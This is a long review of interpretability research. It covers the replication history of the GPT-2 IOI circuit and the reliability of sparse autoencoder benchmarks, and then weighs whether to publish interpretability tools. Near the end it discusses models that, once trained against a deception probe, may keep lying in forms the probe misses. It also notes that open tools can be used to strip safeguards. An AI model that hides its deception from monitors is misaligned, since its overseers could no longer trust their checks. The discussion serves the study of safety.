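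- **Correction:** when a result is wrong or incomplete, somebody finds out and later work takes account of it.
- **Agreement:** methods that could have given different answers give the same one.

Reuse is the weakest of these tests, because researchers can build on a wrong result for a long time. Rerunning the original code may show only that the program still works. Two lines of research have a long enough record to apply the tests to: work on a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, which researchers have re-examined since 2022, and work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

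### A circuit for choosing the right name

Most readers would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own attention weights.

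The team traced the calculation backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one part of the model sends to another. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and raise the logit for her name. Two "negative" name movers lower that logit, and eight backup heads take over if someone switches off the name movers.

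On 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, the model ranked the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To test the circuit, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87 per cent of the original.

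Wang and colleagues also published a test that their circuit failed. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model should have the same effect. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire logit difference, so the model had relevant components that the circuit lacked. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads kept about as much of the logit difference as the full circuit, so the 87 per cent figure is weak evidence for the circuit's details.

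The circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

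### What later researchers did with the circuit

Wang and colleagues could only guess why a model would have heads that lower the right answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation for one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0). When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

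The researchers tested this on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and found that 76.9 per cent of its effect remained. This is a strong case of reuse, because it extended a finding about one artificial task to what the head does on ordinary text.

Copy suppression also partly explains why the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent when Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers. McDougall and colleagues showed that the negative heads contribute to this self-repair because they stop suppressing "Mary" when nothing predicts it strongly. The two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the repair, and the backup heads use a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues report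 evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Most later papers use the circuit as a test case for new methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls IOI the most replicated task in circuit-finding research and checks six algorithms against the known classes of heads. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers also use the task to test whether their tools work on state-space models such as Mamba.

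Published accuracy figures can differ even for a task this familiar. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy as about 80 per cent, while the original study by Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 per cent. The two papers probably scored the model differently. Wang and colleagues only checked whether the right name ranked above the other name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also compares the two names' logits, and it calls the model's performance near perfect. Requiring the right name to outrank every other token would be a stricter test.

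### How the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87 per cent has held up less well than the heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders identified six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, such as what to replace an activation with and whether to replace it at every token (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024). No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

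Miller and colleagues then varied how they tested the IOI circuit. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence (resample ablation) gave lower scores than using averages. Averaging over more sentences raised the score, and so did naming the two people in a different order. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections, which fits the original claim better, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

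A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before dividing or average the percentages afterwards. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

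Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, whereas replacing it with its average over similar sentences preserves that information. With mean ablation, the 87 per cent therefore measures only how well the circuit picks the right name, given that a name is due. This doesn't refute the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads, but it does mean that scores from two papers aren't comparable unless the ablations match.

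### The prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong

In the latest assessment, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues examined GPT-2 small's errors, which all these averages hide. The model chooses the wrong name on a little under 1 per cent of IOI prompts, and a complete explanation should cover those too. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts, kept all 884 errors and a sample of the correct answers, and counted how often each circuit made the same choice as the model.

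They tested the original circuit and three found by algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The logit score in the table is 1 for a circuit that matches the model's average logit difference and 0 for an empty circuit.

| Circuit | Ablation | Logit score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when it is wrong |
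|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | Mean | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Original, 26 heads | Resample | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | Mean | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that always picked the right one would score 100 per cent in the fourth column and 0 in the last. The original circuit comes close to that under mean ablation, but it still makes the same choice as the model on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts because errors are rare.

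To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads whose output, when restored at particular tokens, would bring the errors back. Adding 63 such outputs raised agreement on errors from 14 to 75 per cent on a new set of prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached a median of 29 per cent agreement on errors. Adding a constant bonus for the wrong name, a simple way to produce errors, reached 20 per cent.

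The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing the information from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack" restored the right name in 107 cases. Most of the errors still passed through the known heads, since the original circuit made 120 of the 137 mistakes when the team fed it only the altered S-inhibition signal. So the S-inhibition heads and name movers do roughly what Wang and colleagues thought, but they also respond to inputs that the 2022 account left out.

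This line of work has corrected itself well. Later papers gave precise reasons for doubting the original score and then filled in part of what was missing. The methods agree with each other less well, producing circuits whose sizes differ by a factor of 25, although all the circuits pick the right name almost every time the model does.

The gap between correct answers and errors also appears on tasks other than IOI, though part of it may be an artefact there. Models tend to make mistakes on close decisions, which any imprecise copy will sometimes fail to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues compared equally close decisions on science questions, several of the gaps shrank, and one reversed. For IOI, a gap remained in every configuration they list.

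### SAEs from early promise to DeepMind's change of course

In 2023, two groups showed that SAEs could split the activations of small language models into features that were easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic then trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and made the model talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a single feature. Many researchers soon reused SAEs, but it remained hard to tell whether one SAE was better than another because each paper measured quality differently.

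The 2025 benchmark suite *SAEBench* gave researchers a common set of measurements. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard. Its sparse probing test checks whether a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from a handful of features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and checks whether switching off a few features removes that association. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the features for one class damages the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes.

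Evidence against SAEs appeared at around the same time. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built from SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. Chanin reports that the SAE classifiers did worse, even with few examples, wrong labels or unfamiliar data, where readable features might have been expected to help. On AxBench, steering with SAEs had already worked less well than prompting.

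Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the first Gemma Scope eight months earlier, published its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks of a kind absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, but classifiers built on SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs on chat data closed roughly half the gap. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

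That decision was a judgement about how one team should spend its time. The comparison also favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples. An SAE might still help someone who doesn't know what to look for. But many researchers had hoped SAEs would also be better at such practical tasks, and they weren't. The same company published Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, so it continued to supply SAEs to others after making research on them a lower priority.

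### Testing SAEs where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, or whether it has any, so a poor result can always have two explanations. The SAE may have missed the features, or the model may not store concepts in the way that SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed the second possibility by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves:

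a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here each d is the direction of one feature, c is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in only 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees to imitate the way concepts nest, as spaniels do within dogs. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. On average, 34 features are active at once.

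The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations and treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it resembled most. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, which was trained on the correct labels, reached 0.97. A design called Matching Pursuit, which chooses features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee correct features.

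Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that concepts are directions. Their result shows that SAEs can fail even when that assumption is true, but it can't show that the assumption is true of real models, where the SAEs may fail and the assumption may also be false. The SAEs also had only 4,096 features to represent 16,384 true ones, which pushes them to blend several true features into one. The researchers chose this mismatch because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE.

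### Auditing the benchmarks

In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped to write *SAEBench*, published an audit of six of its measurements. He began by running each of them five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

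before the difference is reliable at the usual 95 per cent level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having only five runs.

| Measurement | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
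| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the first before a researcher could trust a single comparison.

Chanin next measured SAEs repeatedly while they were training on Gemma 2 2B. A sensible score should rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP fell over training when he calculated them by switching off 500 features, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs when he switched off ten features, its usual setting.

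Finally, he applied the same kinds of test to 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data and compared each score with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones. For sparse probing with 16 features, the rank correlation was as high as 0.87. For TPP at its usual setting, it was about zero. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten features and −0.64 with 500, so worse SAEs tended to score higher with 500 features. Even at the usual setting, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE that was perfect by construction.

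He recommends dropping SCR and TPP. The other measurements can distinguish very different SAEs but are less reliable for the small changes researchers usually want to compare. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 scores showed a reliable difference, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. On several other scores, each set of training runs had a different top-scoring variant.

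Chanin's evidence from artificial data depends on how realistic the data are. The correlation for SCR ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when he changed the settings of the artificial model. He measured the fall in scores during training on a real language model, so that result doesn't have this weakness.

As Chanin notes, Korznikov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on automatic labels, sparse probing and targeted edits. This is a problem for SAEs in general, because a good score on such a test may be weak evidence of what the SAE has learned.

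### Whether the same features come back

If a feature is a real part of a language model, a second SAE ought to find it again. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that they shared about 30 per cent of their features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether more training data helps. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

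They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity to that partner exceeded 0.7 in both. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: recovered | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
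| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Two SAEs can thus perform almost equally well at reconstruction even when fewer than half of their features correspond closely. Having the same partner is, by itself, weak evidence that two features correspond. In one such pair, the feature in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

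The true rate of reproduction may be lower than these figures. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same number, out of many thousands, in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs began training from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting points would probably have less in common.

Anyone who uses a single feature as evidence should train the SAE again and check whether the feature reappears. The repeated training runs in Gemma Scope 2 already allow this check for some layers. SAEs as a group pass the test of reuse, and the audit is a good example of correction. They do worst on reproduction, at least for individual features.

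### How common code helps and misleads

Public tools made many of these checks possible. Chanin's noise measurements used a publicly available SAE and benchmark, so sceptics can repeat them. SynthSAEBench, which extends the SAELens library, was part of the audit three months after its release. Chanin and colleagues described the problem of feature absorption in Gemma Scope within two months of the set's publication. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library for testing circuits in TransformerLens models under different ablations. Zhang and colleagues built on it two years later when they re-examined the IOI circuit.

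The same dependence can spread a mistake, as happened with version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dumas's report explains how the silent bugs arose but doesn't establish how many published conclusions they affected. A flawed measurement can spread in the same way even when the code has no bugs. SCR and TPP were part of the standard suite for more than a year before the audit. Ghosh and colleagues still reported both metrics five months after the audit, and they acknowledge that any flaws in *SAEBench* carry over to their conclusions. They found TPP remarkably insensitive to the amount of training data, which may reflect a property of TPP rather than of SAEs.

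Shared tools also draw researchers to the same few models. *IBCircuit* (2026) presents a new way of finding circuits and tests it mainly on GPT-2, with two tasks chosen because others had already studied them. *CircuitKIT* uses GPT-2 small partly because it is the only size at which all six of its algorithms fit comfortably in memory. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) also studies IOI on that model. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a similarly common choice in work on SAEs, used both by Chanin and by Ghosh and colleagues. Each choice is reasonable, since a new method needs a known answer to compare with. But because so many studies make the same choices, researchers understand GPT-2, a 2019 model, extremely well and have much less evidence about whether their methods work on other models.

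Results can also agree because they were obtained with the same method, not because they are right about the model. Miller and colleagues found a clear case in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One of these transformers computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, so an earlier study had counted it as part of the circuit. The three algorithms being tested used resample ablation, which here replaces the positions with identical ones and changes nothing, so they left the connection out and scored lower. When Miller and colleagues also used resample ablation to define the correct circuit, all three algorithms scored perfectly. The scores don't prove which definition is right, because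 that depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

The IOI circuit is now so well known that an AI agent which reports the same heads may be repeating what it has read, a newer risk of this kind. Its agreement with the published circuit would then be no evidence that its analysis works. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, describes the circuit, lists some of its heads and credits it to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

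### Whether researchers need to agree on what a feature is

The two lines of work differ partly because they study different kinds of objects. Head 7 in layer 10 is the same object in every copy of GPT-2 small, so McDougall and colleagues could correct Wang and colleagues without first settling what a head is. An SAE feature exists only in a particular trained SAE, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether two groups have found the same one, such as the threshold of 0.7 that Ghosh and colleagues used. That rule depends on what the researchers think a feature is.

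Researchers don't agree on what a feature is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the lack of a satisfactory definition among the field's unsolved problems. The survey also questions whether concepts always correspond to single directions, and whether researchers should be taking apart activations at all instead of the mechanisms that produce them. SAEs ignore how features are arranged relative to one another, and that arrangement may carry information.

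Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention two alternatives to the idea that each concept corresponds to one direction. In one, a concept can occupy a curved surface, as numbers seem to lie along a helix in some models. In the other, activations are mixtures of points inside many-sided shapes, which arise because attention forms weighted averages.

These views lead to different interpretations of the same data. Suppose a model stores the days of the week around a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with seven features and another with ten, and few of them would match. If features are directions, at least one SAE has failed. If the circle is the real object, both SAEs have captured it, and few features match because each SAE divided the circle differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues that fits the second interpretation. It found that the features that change from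 one training run to the next tend to lie in subspaces that stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs will converge on the same features given enough data, but their proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary, which is the point in dispute.

A field can make progress without a settled theory of features if it has tests that everyone accepts. Geneticists mapped genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, because they agreed on how to recognise one from patterns of inheritance. A comparable test for SAEs would compare features by the texts they flag rather than by their directions. If two independently trained SAEs each have a feature labelled "deception", researchers can give both the same thousand texts and count how often they flag the same ones. A high count would matter to someone building a monitor even if the directions differ, and a low count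 would be a reason not to rely on either feature, whichever theory of features turns out to be correct.

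## Deciding whether to release a tool that could speed up capabilities

The checks on GPT-2 circuits and SAEs were possible largely because researchers had published their code and trained networks. Capabilities researchers can download the same files, and people in AI safety have argued for years about whether that is a reason to publish less.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) favour publication unless it advances capabilities more than alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They argue that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who can build on one another's work, and that publishing also attracts newcomers, helps researchers' careers and exposes mistakes. The argument that publication will sometimes advance capabilities more than alignment has three premises.

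### Premise one: understanding makes improvement easier

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a better understanding of machine learning to lead to better models, much as better knowledge of biology led to better medicine. Interpretability research could directly produce a better design, give a capabilities researcher an idea, or speed up experiments by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept. In 2023, they knew of no improvement that had come directly from interpretability research, but they knew of two capabilities papers inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads. The researchers behind both had confirmed the influence.

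The usual reply is that few lasting gains in capabilities have followed. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves say that most advances came from broad insights combined with trial and error. A commenter on Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, knew of other capabilities papers that credited interpretability, but of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Wache didn't expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer either, but reading about them made her take the danger more seriously, because she had previously thought it was mostly theoretical.

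Potts thinks this record is unfair to the field. In one of his older examples, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus built a leading image classifier using a new method of tracing a network's decisions. Alibaba's work on Qwen has since produced some modest gains in language models.

The lack of large gains so far is also limited evidence about future gains. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. A commenter on a related post by Nate Soares pointed out that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, which could push companies to look for ideas in interpretability research instead.

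In a signed opinion in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Stephen Casper notes that many techniques make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task. He thinks publishing these techniques may be especially important, since capabilities researchers have little use for them. This argument doesn't apply to TransformerLens or SAELens, which let people study a model without making it worse.

### Premise two: what helps safety more also helps capabilities more

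Hobbhahn and Chan think a tool's value for capabilities is probably proportional to its value for alignment. If so, interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it isn't yet useful for much. Another contributor, Lucius, thinks alignment will require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is about as good as GPT-2. He expects that anyone who understands them that well could also build far more capable models.

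Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability research is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects researchers to find such insights before they understand AI well enough to make it safe, so they would need to start working privately before they find them. He would like researchers from different organisations to form a network, share freely within it and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

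Proportionality alone doesn't justify publishing now and stopping later. Suppose a tool does an amount s of good for safety and an amount k × s of harm through capabilities. Its net value is then

s − ks = s(1 − k)

A more powerful tool does more good if k is below 1, but even a weak tool does harm if k is above 1. Changing policy as tools improve therefore makes sense only if we expect k to rise, or if openness has a benefit that doesn't grow with a tool's power. Soares sees such a benefit, because he thinks the field needs to grow and that secrecy would hinder this.

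Neel Nanda agrees that real success would help both safety and capabilities, but expects interpretability to be far better on balance than most capabilities work. Casper expects different kinds of interpretability research to have very different effects, so one value of k for the whole field would be misleading. Hobbhahn and Chan take a similar view and consider foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. Probes and other detection methods seem safer to them, and finding one more circuit carries very little risk.

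The lack of large capability gains isn't entirely reassuring, because the safety gains have been small too. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought interpretability had produced as few improvements in alignment as in capabilities. In 2025, Potts still couldn't point to a safety success.

### Premise three: more people work on capabilities

Most machine-learning researchers want to make models better, or have careers that reward them for it. According to Hobbhahn and Chan, most readers of a widely published finding will therefore care more about capabilities than alignment. If capabilities are also easier to improve than alignment, as several of Wache's commenters believe, open publication seems to help capabilities more.

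A tool can speed up safety research more than capabilities research even if it saves capabilities researchers more time in total, because the safety field is smaller. Suppose there are 500 safety researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, and a new library saves each user a tenth of their working time. If half of the safety researchers and 1 per cent of the capabilities researchers use it, it saves 25 person-years of safety work and 50 person-years of capabilities work each year. That speeds up safety research by 5 per cent and capabilities research by 0.1 per cent.

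These numbers are made up, but they show why counting users can mislead. If safety research has to keep pace with capabilities, the percentages matter more than the person-years. The comparison works less well for ideas, because a single reader who uses a finding to design a better architecture can publish the design and benefit the whole capabilities field. The number of capabilities researchers is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a foundational finding than to withhold a library.

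Another of Wache's commenters questioned whether capabilities would gain more just because they are easier to improve. A workable alignment method could be extremely valuable if nobody has a good one, while another way to make a model more capable may change little if there are already many.

### How secrecy affects tools

The forum writer 1a3orn argues in a comment on Soares's post that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a small group might find in secret. But interpretability also produces software, which improves as thousands of people report bugs, correct the documentation and add options. 1a3orn's example is PyTorch, the library that both TransformerLens and nnsight depend on.

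The history of the interpretability tools supports this, since outsiders found several of their faults, including feature absorption in Gemma Scope. A private network of the kind Soares wants could find some faults too, but it would have fewer people looking and fewer kinds of models to test.

1a3orn accepts that good public libraries would probably speed up capabilities. In the comment's scenario, capabilities in five years' time are six months further ahead than they would be without any interpretability tools, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily, and people do so to improve them. 1a3orn prefers this to a world without the libraries or the six-month speedup.

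### When six months would be a fair price

Suppose a dangerous AI system would arrive in five years without the libraries and in four and a half years with them. Safety researchers would then have 10 per cent less time, so they would have to work about 11 per cent faster to get the same amount done (5/4.5 ≈ 1.11). The tools would have to provide a larger speed-up if they take time to become useful or help with only part of the work.

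| Assumption | How much the tools must speed up the work they help with |
|---|---|
| They help all safety work from the start | 11% |
| They help all safety work, but only after three years | 33% |
| They help a fifth of safety work from the start | 56% |
| They help a fifth of safety work, but only after three years | 167% |
| They help all safety work from the start, and companies' private tools would have cost three of the six months anyway | 6% |

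In the second row, researchers have a year and a half left to do two years' work. The last row is lower because keeping the public libraries secret would have delayed the dangerous system by only three months.

Releasing the tools looks like a good trade if they help with a large part of safety work, become reliable early, and give companies little that they wouldn't have built themselves. It looks like a bad one if researchers need the tools for only a small part of the problem or if the tools start working only shortly before a dangerous system arrives. Better software also won't speed up safety work that needs time rather than effort, such as a law that takes a parliament two years to pass.

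Inspection must also reveal the problems that matter and lead people to act on them. SAE classifiers missed some harmful requests that simple probes caught, and attribution graphs mostly failed on a request with scrambled spelling. A developer who inspects a model with such tools and finds nothing may feel safer than she should. One who finds a problem may still release the model if a competitor is close behind.

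The developer of a new tool has to decide only whether releasing it is worth its own effect on capabilities, which is much smaller than the combined effect of all the existing libraries. Nobody today is choosing between having all those libraries and having none, because they already exist and nobody can recall the copies.

### Choosing what to work on

Nanda and Casper both think researchers should consider the risk before they start a project. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Nanda writes that most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Casper thinks it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it shouldn't stand to profit from the results.

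Nanda cares more about the culture of the field than about rules for publication. He wants a large field that values true understanding of models, and would be sad if the most prestigious work were making models better. He accepts that a large field will include people who are excited about capabilities, and calls "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He does worry about direct effects on capabilities, and suggests asking whether a result would help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. But he thinks worrying about indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field, would paralyse researchers.

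Potts gives nearly the opposite advice. He wants interpretability researchers to make more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety, partly because this would win over sceptical colleagues. If the field follows that advice, a growing share of its new tools will be designed to improve capabilities.

Casper also questions whether mechanistic interpretability deserves so much attention, since much of it may matter little to engineers in either safety or capabilities. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers helped develop, was already "changing the world" in 2023. Soares agrees that other work is more urgent, and says that efforts to keep AI research private should start with direct capabilities research.

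### Making the decision

The maker of a tool can start by asking whether its ideas, code or artifacts might help capabilities. If the risk lies in the idea, keeping the code private achieves little once the paper is out.

She can then ask who would gain. Free code and trained SAEs mostly help university groups and small companies, few of which are building the most capable models. But an insight that makes training cheaper would save the most money for the companies that spend the most on training.

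The effect of releasing a tool also depends on what already exists. A new library similar to nnsight would give capabilities researchers almost nothing, but it wouldn't help safety researchers much either. Withholding the first tool of its kind can delay other people's work, but only until someone else builds one. Makers should also consider misuse, since people can use open interpretability tools to weaken the safeguards of models they have downloaded.

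If the answers leave her worried, she still has several options short of secrecy.

| Option | Who gets access | Main drawback | Can the maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | A few trusted colleagues | Newcomers never see it | Only if nobody passes it on |
| Network across organisations | Members who promise not to use it for capabilities | Somebody has to vet the members | Only if nobody passes it on |
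| Publish the finding, keep the code or weights | Everyone gets the idea | Others can't easily check the result | The idea, no; the files, yes |
| Hosted service | Users the operator accepts | The operator pays to run it | Yes, for future use |
| Release only for older or smaller models | Everyone | Results may not apply to the newest models | No |
| Full release | Everyone | Anyone can use it for any aim | No |

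Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing". Work with a high potential to advance capabilities goes first to a few trusted people and organisations, while work with a low potential goes to everyone. Wider publication can mean a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, then a preprint, and finally a conference paper. Each step reaches more people, and usually a smaller share of them care about alignment. A forum post can still reach a very large audience through a popular social media thread.

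Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution by default because a researcher can't unpublish an insight. But they don't want this to frighten beginners, and consider it very unlikely that a first project done without a mentor could do much harm. For established researchers, a private period before release gives colleagues time to notice a dangerous use, though it tends to favour people who already know the right colleagues.

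The options in the middle of the table are easy to overlook. Wache suggests learning from military researchers, who share results with one another without making them public. Another commenter on Soares's post proposes honour-based or legal agreements, lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, but admits these would make research less efficient. Lucius wanted such arrangements in place early, because researchers might not have time to set them up after a dangerous discovery.

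### What the makers of the main tools did

TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight are fully public. Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, has argued in this debate for going "full steam ahead" on good interpretability research in general, publishing it and making it easy to build on, because he thinks the field is crucial to alignment and still not very good at its task. His argument fits a library well, since a library mostly speeds up work that others could already do.

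Other developers chose options from the middle of the table, though concern about spillovers may not have been the reason. NDIF is a hosted service, and Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer cover only models whose weights are public. Goodfire has published SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models, but in July 2026 it offered Silico, its platform for training language models, only in a private test.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their releases by describing what outsiders would gain. Those are good reasons for a public release, but they leave out how much the tools would speed up a capabilities team's work.

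By the criteria above, these releases are fairly easy to defend. None of them revealed a new way to build a more capable model, and the documented gains, such as less language mixing, are small. Large companies still have an advantage that no release policy for public tools can remove, because they can apply everything outsiders publish to their own best models, which outsiders can't inspect.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

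Hobbhahn and Chan also mentioned the danger of "leaking the alignment test set". If researchers publish a good detector of deception, companies might train their models against it until the models pass while still deceiving in ways the detector misses. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this much less important than gains in capabilities, but by 2026 it was at the centre of the debate.

Suppose a model lies in 100 of 1,000 answers and a probe catches 90 of the lies. The developer then trains the model to avoid setting off the probe, which now flags only nine answers. The model may now lie only ten times, with the probe still catching 90% of the lies. Or it may still lie 100 times, but represent most of the lies in a form the probe can't detect. The developer sees nine flagged answers in both cases and needs another detector to tell them apart.

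Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training models on the output of interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026) quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about straightforward uses of the technique in language models.

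Goodfire wants to develop such training. In February 2026, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the same month, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a plan to use interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each training example. The essay describes texts in which a model solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on them would teach both habits. To see this in advance, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

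score = average over tokens of f · (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength at a token, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient that training would apply to the residual stream at that token. The scores show which features training on the texts would affect. A developer could then keep the changes related to maths and leave out those related to pirates.

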